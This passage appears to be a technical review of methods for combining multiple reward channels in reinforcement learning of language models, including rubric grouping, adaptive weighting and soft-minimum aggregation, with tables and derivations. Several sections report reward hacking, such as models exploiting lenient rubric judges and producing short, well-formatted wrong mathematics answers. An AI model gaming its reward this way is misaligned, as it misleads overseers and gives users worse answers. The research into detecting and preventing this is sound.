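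ProRubric also adds a *failure clause* to each dimension, a sentence naming something that voids the dimension whatever else the answer contains. One training prompt comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns its 32 criteria into four dimensions, weighted 59 for recognising the emergency, 118 for the possible diagnoses, 36 for the tests and 20 for clear communication. The emergency dimension fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

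ProRubric still adds up the scores across dimensions. An answer to the car accident prompt that fails the emergency dimension but passes the other three earns 174 of 233 points, or 75%. ProRubric therefore reduces compensation within a dimension but not between dimensions.

The next table gives the main results for the 4B model. All trained rows are averages of three runs.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length (characters) |
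|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, plus one appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Grouped, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
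| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Grouping alone raised appropriateness by 8.9 points, about a third of the 28.1 points by which the sum had lowered it. ProRubric raised it by 10.8 points and had the highest average over seven benchmarks, 46.9 against 45.6 for the sum. At 8B, ProRubric scored 45.8 on appropriateness, compared with 29.5 for the sum.

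None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its level before training. ProRubric's 4B model scored 36.8, still 17 points below the untrained model, and the two blind judges disagreed about which model gave better answers. The study calls this a trade-off because the untrained model misses most of the checklist. A developer who cares mainly about getting the decision right might still reasonably prefer not to train.

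Grouping the criteria without rewording them is the cleanest test of aggregation here, because ProRubric also rewrites the criteria. The model that writes the dimensions is told to resolve contradictions between criteria, and the failure clauses penalise things that no criterion mentioned.

### What the controls rule out

Length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness. Halving the response limit made the answers 42% shorter and left appropriateness almost unchanged, but they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this control is weaker than the 42% cut suggests. The run with one overall score is stronger evidence, because its answers were nearly as long as those from the run trained on the sum, yet its appropriateness was almost 11 points higher.

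Changing the weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical, removed the weight from formatting and duplicate items, and penalised needless tests. Appropriateness ended at 25.3. Tripling is a small change in a checklist of 20 to 30 items, so the result doesn't show that larger weights would fail.

The penalty for drifting from the reference model can't be the cause, since the main runs had none and adding a strong one helped. With a coefficient of 0.04, the sum scored 49.3 on appropriateness but only 28.4 on coverage, so the model had learned little. At 0.01, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. The researchers had predicted that ProRubric would lead by at least 5 points at 0.04, but it led by 4.3.

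In another experiment, fine-tuning the model on ready-made answers, each the best of six by rubric score, raised its appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. The prompts and checklists therefore don't ruin appropriateness on their own. But imitating good answers differs from reinforcement learning in many ways besides aggregation. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, by 5.7 points.

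The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. The table shows how much of the lost appropriateness each reward recovered according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.6-luna and Doubao-lite, which is related to the model that supplied the training rewards.

| Judge | Untrained | Weighted sum | Grouped, same wording | ProRubric | Share recovered by grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 34.9 | 36.8 | 32% |
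| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 41% |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 50% |

In all three, summing did harm and grouping undid some of it, but the results differ on whether ProRubric's rewriting adds anything. On HealthBench's test of judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65), but it did worse on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). No clinician scored the trained models' answers.

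### Compensation, or missing criteria and lenient judges

The result with one overall score fits poorly with the compensation account. In that run, the training judge read the whole checklist and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The judge could let a strength make up for a weakness, yet appropriateness rose as much as under ProRubric. Partial credit within dimensions also did about as well as all-or-nothing credit. The researchers therefore claim only that scoring each criterion alone and adding up the results is harmful, not that hard conjunction is the better rule.

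A judge that considers several criteria together may detect problems that the criteria don't cover. When the researchers inserted a needless high-risk test, which no criterion forbade, the single overall score fell by 4.5 points, while the weighted sum rose by 0.3. Some of the recovery could therefore come from the judge's general assessment of answer quality, which separate yes-or-no questions exclude.

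The grouped runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* don't settle whether averaging causes the neglect. The judge gave one verdict per group, so these runs changed the question put to the judge as well as the aggregation. Isolating the aggregation would require a run that keeps the separate verdicts and multiplies them, which the study doesn't include. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) held the verdicts fixed and found that different weightings and hierarchies made little difference to how accurately a rubric evaluates responses. But that comparison involved no training, and a model in training can exploit differences that hardly matter when a judge is only grading.

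Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already found a similar reversal and blamed incomplete rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a strong judge. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model to the untrained one on 85.8% of medical prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Over 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little penalised errors or padding.

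One run suggests that missing criteria, as well as averaging, contribute to the neglect. ProRubric added an item to every checklist requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. It gave the item the same weight as an average ProRubric dimension and kept the plain sum. Appropriateness rose to 34.2, nearly the same as the 34.9 from grouping criteria in a conjunction without the new item. Some improvement was likely, because the item covers almost the same things as the clinicians' criteria. Using both changes gave 43.1, so they seem to address partly different problems.

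Errors by the training judge are another possible cause. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, when the judge was weak, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% later. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. *MetaRubric* describes how such errors can look like neglect. If the judge credits a vague statement, an answer that omits a required action can earn as much as one that includes it, however the rewards are combined. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds biases to the judge to study how they lead the model to exploit such errors.

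The ProRubric runs show signs of this. On the clinicians' criteria, the rate at which Doubao-lite passed an answer that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% after training on the sum. Conjunctions don't remove the problem. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the most common error, at 33% of 53,447 cases, was to pass a criterion that required two things when the response contained only one. The same leniency probably affected the grouped reward, so training may have enforced the conjunctions less strictly than the formula implies.

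*Rubric Dropout* (2026) points to template-like answers instead. Its remedy keeps the weighted sum but removes a random part of the checklist before scoring at each step, so the model can't rely on a fixed template. Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence about rubric content is also correlational, with one training run per configuration. These explanations can all be partly true, and the medical experiments don't show how much each contributes.

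### Other subjects

The effect of training on the weighted sum varied widely by subject. On four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition, this training changed the 4B model's appropriateness by −28.9 points in medicine, −11.2 in science, −7.1 in dialogue and +16.0 in writing. ProRubric did better in all four subjects, but the gain in writing shows that a weighted sum isn't enough to cause a decline.

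Grouping with the same wording worked in dialogue, but in science it recovered only about 3 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Science criteria require derivations, which a model can't fake by mentioning a term. Naming an item left the reward unchanged on 195 of 300 answers. The science checklists also had fewer criteria, an average of 7.5 compared with 27 to 32 elsewhere, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the checklist.

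### When correctness is the neglected channel

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 mathematics problems with three rewards, none judged by a language model. Each reward is between 0 and 1. The accuracy reward is 1 for a correct final answer. The format reward is 1 if the response consists only of a reasoning block followed by an answer block. The length reward is 1 up to 2,800 tokens and declines to 0 at 3,000, where generation stops.

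With equal weights, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2, as the model began to write short, well-formatted, wrong answers.

In this experiment, the neglected channel was part of the reward, and every channel measured what it was supposed to. Montero and colleagues worry that strict requirements such as format will be neglected in favour of easier goals, but here format was the easy goal and correctness was neglected.

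Yuan and colleagues call the failure *reward-profile collapse*. First, summing the rewards gives different combinations of them the same total. Most of the early gains then come from the easy reward channels, until correct answers become too rare in the rollout groups for training to reinforce them.

The equal totals alone can't explain this, because a correct, short, well-formatted response still scores 3 against the shortcut's 2. In a group of eight with one such response and seven shortcuts, that response's GRPO advantage would be about 2.5, which would strongly reinforce it. The model also still produced some correct answers. At 9% accuracy, about half of all groups of eight would contain at least one if the problems were equally hard, though fewer would if the successes clustered on easy problems.

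A conflict between the channels is a better explanation. Long reasoning helps with hard problems, but a response that reaches 3,000 tokens before finishing loses format and length, and probably accuracy too. Suppose a long attempt succeeds on all three channels with probability $q$ and otherwise earns nothing. Its expected total is $3q$, while a short wrong answer reliably earns 2. The long attempt pays only if

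$$3q>2,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

On AIME problems, the untrained model's length score was only 26%, so the shortcut was often the better choice. Format and length both depended mostly on finishing in time, so summing the rewards in effect counted finishing twice and correctness once. After GRPO training, this model's average format and length scores differed by less than a point.

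### Adapting the weights

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates each channel's weight during training. It tracks running estimates of the channel's mean reward $\mu_i$, its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and its latest change $\Delta_i$. With $\bar\mu$ for the average of the means, three factors determine the weight:

$$S_i=\mathrm{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu-\mu_i)\big),\quad V_i=1+\lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i+\epsilon},\quad P_i=\mathrm{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_i),$$

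$$w_i=K\,\frac{S_iV_iP_i}{\sum_j S_jV_jP_j}.$$

$K$ is the number of channels, and the function $\mathrm{softplus}(x)=\ln(1+e^x)$ is smooth, positive and increasing. The constants $k_s$, $\lambda$ and $k_p$ set how strongly each factor responds, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. $S$ is large for a channel that lags behind the others, $V$ is large for one that varies a lot relative to its mean, and $P$ is large for one that has stalled or is getting worse.

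Suppose accuracy, format and length are all pass-or-fail, and their averages are steady at 0.2 for accuracy and 0.95 for each of the others. With the settings used for mathematics, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.8 and the others about 0.11 each. A short wrong answer then earns 0.22 instead of 2, and a long attempt has the higher expected reward if it succeeds more than about 7% of the time.

At any step, AMRP is still a weighted sum, but its weights make a low score on one channel much harder to offset and low scores on the others much easier. So the experiment tests whether equal fixed weights were a bad choice, not whether summing channels is a mistake in general.

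Yuan and colleagues compared AMRP with two rules from *DRBO* (Dynamic Reward Balancing Optimization; Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025). DRBO-inverse gives more weight to channels with low average rewards, and DRBO-delta gives more weight to channels that have recently improved. Each cell below gives accuracy / format / length scores, averaged over three mathematics tests. Before training, the Qwen model scored 55.92 / 25.58 / 56.42 and DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 8.49 / 19.93 / 68.51.

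| Weights | Qwen, GRPO | Qwen, GDPO | Qwen, PPO | DeepSeek-Math, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and fixed | 37.53 / 94.36 / 94.18 | 52.54 / 86.20 / 85.83 | 54.34 / 53.47 / 55.76 | 15.87 / 97.80 / 97.80 |
| DRBO-delta | 51.15 / 95.59 / 95.48 | 51.37 / 23.66 / 55.01 | 49.57 / 22.68 / 49.06 | 16.38 / 65.29 / 45.67 |
| DRBO-inverse | 43.52 / 97.03 / 96.91 | 42.96 / 99.61 / 99.61 | 55.67 / 2.40 / 58.78 | 16.01 / 93.17 / 94.27 |
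| AMRP | 60.72 / 70.19 / 69.34 | 57.24 / 66.38 / 65.79 | 57.79 / 49.33 / 59.42 | 18.60 / 97.19 / 97.12 |

For Qwen under GRPO, AMRP raised accuracy by 23 points over equal weights but lowered the format score by 24 points. On AIME, where problems are hardest, only 43% of AMRP's responses had the right format. If format had been a strict requirement, AMRP would have failed it more often than equal weights did. The average of all three scores was also lower under AMRP (66.75) than under equal weights (75.35), so the result can be called more balanced only if accuracy is the main concern.

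A fixed weighting of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the others reached an accuracy of 45.92, which helped, but much less than AMRP did. These weights were far less uneven than those in the example above, and Yuan and colleagues report no fixed weighting as uneven as that example. Some of AMRP's advantage may therefore come from putting large weights on accuracy rather than from adapting the weights.

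Equal weights did much less harm under other algorithms. Accuracy fell by 18 points under GRPO, 3 under GDPO and less than 2 under PPO, although the PPO model also made much less progress on format. DeepSeek-Math's accuracy nearly doubled with equal weights under GRPO. Summing the rewards was therefore not enough on its own to cause the collapse, which appeared in one model with one algorithm, under a tight token limit.

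Yuan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained models to answer questions with citations. With equal weights, Llama-3.1-8B's citation score on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, rose from 38.87 to 71.71, while its correctness score fell from 21.67 to 14.83. AMRP raised the citation score to 76.98 and the correctness score to 65.33. Since both scores improved, they weren't inherently in conflict, and training with equal weights had missed a much better solution. However, the test had only 200 questions, and an automatic check produced the correctness scores.

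In a third setting, a reward model scored helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together. Equal weights worked well there, and AMRP improved the average by only about half a point. This fits the idea that averaging does the most harm when channels conflict. But equal weights may not give graded scores like these equal influence. As *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* points out, a judge may separate good from bad responses more widely on some criteria than on others.

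### Favouring the lowest channel

The poor results of DRBO-inverse under GDPO matter for any remedy that concentrates on low scores. Its accuracy was 42.96, almost ten points below that of equal weights, while format and length were nearly perfect. In outline, the rule sets each weight in proportion to

$$\frac{W_j}{1+\bar R_j},$$

where $W_j$ is the importance chosen by the developer and $\bar R_j$ is the channel's average reward over training so far. The full rule also has a bonus for channels that the algorithm has sampled less often.

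When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the denominator lies between 1 and 2, so without the bonus no channel can get more than twice the weight of another. With accuracy at 0.43 and the other two near 1, accuracy would receive about 41% of the weight, still less than format and length together. That would explain a weak effect but not a harmful one. The harm may come from the starting point, because a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a channel is hard or important. The untrained model scored lowest on format, at 26%, so the rule would have begun by favouring the channel that was easiest to improve.

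This is only a guess, and the numbers are noisy. Under PPO, DRBO-inverse ended with 2.40% correct format, although it should have given format the most weight. Yuan and colleagues ran each configuration once. Their AIME test repeats 30 distinct problems 32 times each, but the repeats add little information because they always took the model's most probable output. AMRP's average accuracy under GRPO ranged from 54.45 to 60.72 depending on its settings, and the reported setting was the best one they tried. Even the lowest of these is well above the 37.53 for equal weights, but the spread is larger than AMRP's lead under GDPO or PPO.

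DRBO-inverse also did better than equal weights in Chen and colleagues' original experiments. On a set of online shopping tasks, it did so for all three models they trained, by 5.7 points for Llama-3-8B and by 0.6 and 1.6 points for two smaller models. On questions with citations, it did better in three of four comparisons, by a point or less. The shopping channels belong to separate tasks, such as translation and product ranking, so a response can't make up for a bad translation with a good ranking. The largest gains therefore came where compensation within a response was impossible, and probably reflect a better division of training effort between tasks.

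## The variance penalty and the soft minimum

Montero and colleagues penalise the variance among the standardised rewards of a single response. Responses A (1, −1) and B (0, 0) have the same mean, but A has a variance of 1 and B has a variance of 0, so subtracting a variance penalty ranks B higher. Two formulas can set the penalty, and they give different results in some simple cases.

### Other things called reward variance

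Training also depends on the variance in reward between responses in a rollout group, and more of this variance is better. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains that the gradient of the expected reward vanishes when this variance is low. Scaling up the rewards doesn't help much, because an estimate of a tiny gradient from a few samples may be mostly noise, and scaling amplifies the noise too.

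*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* uses "variance-aware" in this sense. One of its rewards is the share of rubric points earned, raised to the power 1.2, plus a small bonus for long rubrics. A response that meets 17 of 18 equally weighted criteria gets 93% of the maximum. This reward creates useful differences between responses but does little to stop strengths from offsetting a failure. It isn't a version of RVPO, despite the similar name.

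Montero and colleagues trace their method to risk-sensitive control, where an agent prefers a steady return to a gamble with the same average. Variance in that setting is across possible random outcomes, whereas RVPO penalises variance across a single response's channels, whose scores are already fixed. RVPO doesn't penalise gambles between responses. A policy that produces responses scoring (1, 1) half the time and (−1, −1) the other half averages 0 under the soft minimum, the same as a policy whose responses always score (0, 0).

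RVPO's penalty most closely resembles one used with *ensembles*, which are groups of reward models trained to predict the same human preferences. If the models disagree about a response, their predictions are probably unreliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine the predictions: the mean, the lowest, and the mean minus a coefficient times the variance between models. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) also describes the variance penalty, but objects that ensembles need extra memory and computation.

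Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula for a reward $r$ whose true value is uncertain:

$$\tilde r = -b\,\ln \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-r/b}\right].$$

The constant $b$ sets the degree of caution. If the ensemble has $M$ equally trusted models and $b = 1/k$, this is exactly RVPO's soft minimum with models in place of channels.

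The algebra is the same for ensembles and channels, but the scores vary for different reasons. When four reward models rate a response highly and a fifth rates it poorly, at least one of them is wrong, and a cautious rule avoids rewarding the error. When a correct answer in a broken format scores high on one channel and low on another, both scores are right. So even if penalising disagreement in an ensemble reduces reward hacking, as Hahami and colleagues say earlier studies found, this doesn't show that penalising uneven channel scores reduces constraint neglect.

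Advice about settings doesn't carry over either. Hahami and colleagues set $b$ equal to the coefficient of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, though they note that the two can differ. Under that rule, the drift coefficient of 0.04 that Montero and colleagues use for rubrics would make $k$ equal to 25, but their main schedule for medical questions raises $k$ from 0.5 to 2.

*DecompRL* (2026), a paper on code generation, uses a similar formula with the signs reversed to combine rewards from several attempts at one problem. The reversal gives the best attempts more weight. The combined reward always rises with the fraction $p$ of attempts that succeed, so the same policies remain optimal on any single problem. When combining rewards across channels, however, the choice of formula can change which response ranks highest.

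### Two formulas for the penalty

Let $Z_1,\dots,Z_M$ be the standardised rewards of one response, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across the channels:

$$\mu=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M} Z_j,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}(Z_j-\mu)^2 .$$

The *explicit variance penalty* scores the response as

$$A_{\text{explicit}}=\mu-\beta\sigma^2,$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The *soft minimum*, which is RVPO's main rule, is

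$$A_{\text{soft}}=-\frac1k\,\ln\!\left(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{-kZ_j}\right),$$

where $k$ is the *risk coefficient*. The exponential makes low scores count for more, because $e^{-kZ}$ is large when $Z$ is far below zero and small when it is far above. Taking the logarithm and dividing by $-k$ then returns the result to the original scale. If every channel has the same score, the soft minimum equals that score.

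The rest of GDPO stays the same, and Montero and colleagues report that the new formula adds less than 1% to the training time.

The table scores A, B and two new responses, C and D, with correctness first and format second.

| Response | Mean | Explicit, β = 0.5 | Explicit, β = 1 | Soft minimum, k = 1 | Hard minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, −1) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.43 | −1 |
| B (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
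| C (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D (3, −1) | 1 | −1 | −3 | −0.33 | −1 |

Every rule except the mean ranks B above A. No rule penalises C, because its channel scores are equal; it scores poorly only because its mean is low. The rules differ most on D, which has the same format score as A and a much better correctness score.

The soft minimum also changes the scores in the earlier GRPO example, where one response passes both requirements, two pass one each and one passes neither. Their means under GDPO are 0.87, 0, 0 and −0.87, and their soft minima with k = 1 are 0.87, −0.34, −0.34 and −0.87. The gap between passing both requirements and passing one grows from 0.87 to 1.20, while the gap between passing one and passing neither shrinks from 0.87 to 0.53. Under the hard minimum, a response that passes one requirement would score the same as one that passes neither.

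The correct but badly formatted response still ties with the wrong but well-formatted one. Both formulas give the same result when two channels swap scores, so neither can give one channel more weight than the other.

### An earlier use in drug design

A month before the Apple paper, *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) combined standardised rewards with a soft minimum. It trains language models to modify a molecule so that its poor properties improve while its good ones stay within a set margin. It standardises each property's score within a group of four candidates, then applies the formula with k = 1, but sums the exponentials instead of averaging them. This lowers every score by $\ln M$, which doesn't affect comparisons between candidates for the same molecule.

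The test of the aggregation rule used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Success meant that the target properties improved and the other requirements were still met.

| Training | Success rate (%) | Similarity to the original molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 33.7 | 0.58 |
| GDPO, mean | 9.5 | 0.28 |
| GDPO, soft minimum | 37.3 | 0.57 |
| GRPO, arithmetic mean | 24.2 | 0.35 |
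| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7 | 0.58 |

Unlike the ensemble studies, this experiment applies the soft minimum to separate channels. Averaging the channels seriously hurt performance, and replacing the mean with the soft minimum more than reversed the loss. But the geometric mean, which also gives extra weight to low scores, helped under GRPO too. The result is therefore stronger evidence for limiting how much high scores can offset low ones than for using the soft minimum in particular. Gao and colleagues gained roughly another ten points under both algorithms by reshaping the raw property scores, so the design of the channels mattered as well.

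### How the two formulas are related

Montero and colleagues show that the soft minimum is approximately a variance penalty when the channels nearly agree. Write each score as the response's mean plus a deviation, $Z_j=\mu+\delta_j$. The factor $e^{-k\mu}$ then comes out of the sum:

$$A_{\text{soft}}=\mu-\frac1k\ln\!\left(\frac1M\sum_j e^{-k\delta_j}\right).$$

For small $k\delta_j$, the exponential is approximately $1-k\delta_j+\tfrac12k^2\delta_j^2$. The deviations average to zero and their squares average to $\sigma^2$, so the bracket is about $1+\tfrac12k^2\sigma^2$. Since $\ln(1+y)\approx y$ for small $y$,

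$$A_{\text{soft}}\approx\mu-\frac{k}{2}\sigma^2 .$$

This is the explicit penalty with $\beta=k/2$, so k = 1 matches β = 0.5. Montero and colleagues compared k = 1 with β = 1 in their tool-calling runs, which made the explicit penalty twice as strong as the one implied by k = 1, even for small disagreements.

As $k$ approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the soft minimum becomes the mean, which is GDPO's rule. For the opposite limit, Hahami and colleagues take the lowest score out of the sum instead. In the notation used here, this gives

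$$A_{\text{soft}}=Z_{\min}-\frac1k\ln\!\left(\frac1M\sum_j e^{-k(Z_j-Z_{\min})}\right).$$

When $k$ is very large, all terms except those of the lowest-scoring channels are negligible. If $m$ channels share the lowest score, the soft minimum is about $Z_{\min}+\frac1k\ln(M/m)$, which approaches the hard minimum $Z_{\min}$ as $k$ grows.

### Where the approximation fails

With two channels, the exact penalty depends only on $k$ and the gap between the scores. The next table compares it with the approximation for $k = 1$.

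| Gap between the channels | Penalty under the soft minimum | Approximate penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 2 (response A) | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 4 (response D) | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 2.31 | 4.50 |

The relative error depends on $k$ times the gap, so doubling $k$ halves the gap at which the approximation becomes poor. With $k = 2$, a gap of 2 makes the approximate penalty about 50% too large.

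For large gaps, the explicit penalty can push a response's score below its lowest channel. D's lowest channel score is −1, but with β = 1 its penalised score is −3. Hahami and colleagues show the same effect in an ensemble of ten reward models, where eight rate a response highly and two rate it low. They point out that no distribution over the models' scores can justify a value below the lowest one. Likewise, no weighted average of a response's channels can fall below its lowest channel.

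The approximation also leaves out the direction of the unevenness. The full expansion by Hahami and colleagues, with $b=1/k$, continues

$$A_{\text{soft}}=\mu-\frac{k}{2}\sigma^2+\frac{k^2}{6}\kappa_3-\cdots,$$

where $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed deviation. It is negative when one score lies far below the others and positive when one lies far above.

Suppose one response scores 0.33 on nine channels and −3 on the tenth, while another scores −0.33 on nine and +3 on the tenth. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the explicit penalty gives them the same score for any β. The soft minimum with k = 1 gives −0.98 to the response with the severe failure and −0.23 to the other. Constraint neglect is about failures, so the soft minimum fits the problem better here.

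Montero and colleagues prefer the soft minimum because a variance computed from few channels rests on few data points and because the quadratic penalty grows without limit. Hahami and colleagues instead treat small samples as a reason to recommend the variance penalty as the default. They say that with five reward models, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71% and the higher-order terms are poorly estimated too.

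Sample size matters for ensembles because their models are a sample of all the reward models that someone might have trained. A response's channels, by contrast, cover everything the developer requires, so the variance of their scores has no sampling error, even when there are only two channels, such as correctness and format. The case for the soft minimum therefore rests on the second reason and on its different treatment of failures and successes.

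### When a better response scores lower

D is at least as good as A on both channels, but the explicit penalty ranks it lower, at −3 against −1 with β = 1 and at −1 against −0.5 with β = 0.5. If both responses appeared in the same group, training would favour the less correct one. The derivative of the score with respect to one channel explains this:

$$\frac{\partial A_{\text{explicit}}}{\partial Z_j}=\frac1M\bigl(1-2\beta(Z_j-\mu)\bigr).$$

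Once a channel's reward exceeds the response's own mean across channels by more than $1/(2\beta)$, raising it further lowers the score, because the penalty grows faster than the mean. With β = 1, that threshold is only half a standard deviation.

The same thing can happen with ordinary checklists. Suppose half of the group passes each of ten criteria, so that a pass is worth +1 and a failure −1. With β = 1, a response that fails every criterion scores −1. One that passes three scores −1.24, and one that passes five scores −1, the same as one that passes none. A model that starts by failing nearly every criterion would get a lower score for its first few successes.

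Finance has the same problem, since investors have long judged portfolios by the mean and variance of their returns. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) observes that this approach "does not always prefer more to less". An investor can sometimes improve a portfolio's ratio of return to risk by giving away part of an unusually large gain. One fix is to set aside any such surplus before calculating the mean and variance.

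With β = 1, applying the repair to the four responses would reduce the correctness scores of A and D to 0, where the explicit penalty gives its highest score when format is −1. Both would then score −0.75. Improving a response would no longer lower its score, but D's extra correctness still would not raise its score. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) identifies this flaw in the repaired rule, which can give two prospects equal values even when one is never worse than the other and sometimes better.

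The soft minimum avoids both faults. Its derivative with respect to a channel is

$$w_j=\frac{\partial A_{\text{soft}}}{\partial Z_j}=\frac{e^{-kZ_j}}{\sum_i e^{-kZ_i}} .$$

These weights are always positive and add to 1, so raising any channel raises the score, though sometimes only slightly. With k = 1, the weights on correctness and format are 0.5 and 0.5 for B, 0.12 and 0.88 for A, and 0.02 and 0.98 for D. A small improvement in A's format raises its score about seven times as much as an equal improvement in its correctness. Each standard deviation by which one channel lies below another multiplies its relative weight by $e^k$, which is 1.6 for k = 0.5 and 7.4 for k = 2.

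The soft minimum's weights are different for every response. AMRP, the method that Yuan and colleagues tested on mathematics, recalculates its weights during training but uses the same ones for all responses at any given step. Under the soft minimum, format can have most of the weight in a correct but malformed answer, while correctness can have most of it in a tidy but wrong one. But RVPO still gives the model only one advantage per response. The weights show how that number would change if a channel's reward changed, but the update doesn't identify which channel to fix.

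Hahami and colleagues also derive their formula as the result of a contest with an imagined adversary, and this explains where the weights come from. Translated to channels, the adversary chooses weights $q_j$ to make the response look as bad as possible, but pays for moving away from equal weights $u$:

$$A_{\text{soft}}=\min_q\left\{\sum_j q_jZ_j+\frac1k D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,u)\right\}.$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the adversary's best choice is $w_j$. For A with $k = 1$, the weighted average is −0.76 and the KL penalty is 0.33, for a total of −0.43. A larger $k$ reduces the penalty for any given weights, and in the limit the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest channel without penalty.

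### A cap on compensation

The soft minimum still allows some compensation. D scores higher than A because its better correctness makes up for a little of the format failure. But there is a limit to how far good channels can raise the score. The limit isn't taken from any of these papers, though it follows in one step from the expression in which Hahami and colleagues factor out the lowest score. The lowest channel contributes $e^0=1$ to the sum there, and the others contribute something positive, so the average inside the logarithm is at least $1/M$. Hence

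$$Z_{\min}\;\le\;A_{\text{soft}}\;\le\;Z_{\min}+\frac{\ln M}{k}.$$

A response's soft-minimum score can't exceed its lowest channel score by more than $\ln(M)/k$, whereas the mean has no such limit. With k = 1 and two channels, the limit is 0.69, so a response with a format score of −1 can't score above −0.31. D already scores −0.33, so raising its correctness from 3 to 300 would add less than 0.02.

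Montero and colleagues write that the soft minimum saturates toward the hard minimum when the channels disagree strongly. This is true only up to a constant. At a fixed $k$, if one channel is far below all the others, the soft minimum approaches the hard minimum plus the cap, and the cap can be large:

| Number of channels | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 3.22 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
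| 17 | 5.67 | 2.83 | 1.42 |

The medical rubrics in the Apple experiments have 5 to 17 criteria, so the same $k$ allows almost twice as much compensation on the longest rubric as on the shortest.

For example, a response might score −2 on one of 17 channels and +1 on each of the rest. Its mean is 0.82. Its soft minimum is 0.63 for k = 0.5, 0.25 for k = 1 and −0.60 for k = 2. Before the batch normalisation, this response therefore ranks above one that is average on every channel for k = 0.5 and k = 1, but below it for k = 2.

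Strong scores on other channels can lift a response with one failing channel above an average response only if the failing channel is less than $\ln(M)/k$ below zero. For 17 channels and $k = 0.5$, this limit is 5.67, which excludes nothing because the largest shortfall possible in a group of sixteen is about 3.9 standard deviations. The other sixteen channels can fully offset even that shortfall if each is about 0.93 above average, compared with 0.24 under the mean. At the start of their medical schedule, then, Montero and colleagues make compensation harder but still possible, and the soft minimum rules it out for the deepest shortfalls only as $k$ rises.

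A developer could also build declared priorities into the formula. Montero and colleagues list weighted versions of RVPO as future work, since their rule responds to a criterion's difficulty instead of its stated importance. One obvious version replaces $1/M$ with fixed weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to 1:

$$-\frac1k\ln\sum_j\alpha_j e^{-kZ_j}\;\le\;Z_i+\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha_i}\quad\text{for every channel } i.$$

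Dropping every term of the sum except channel $i$'s gives the bound. With sixteen other channels and k = 2, a required channel with half the total weight would have a cap of 0.35, compared with 1.42 if all seventeen channels were weighted equally. Montero and colleagues don't report testing this version.

### Power means and aversion to inequality

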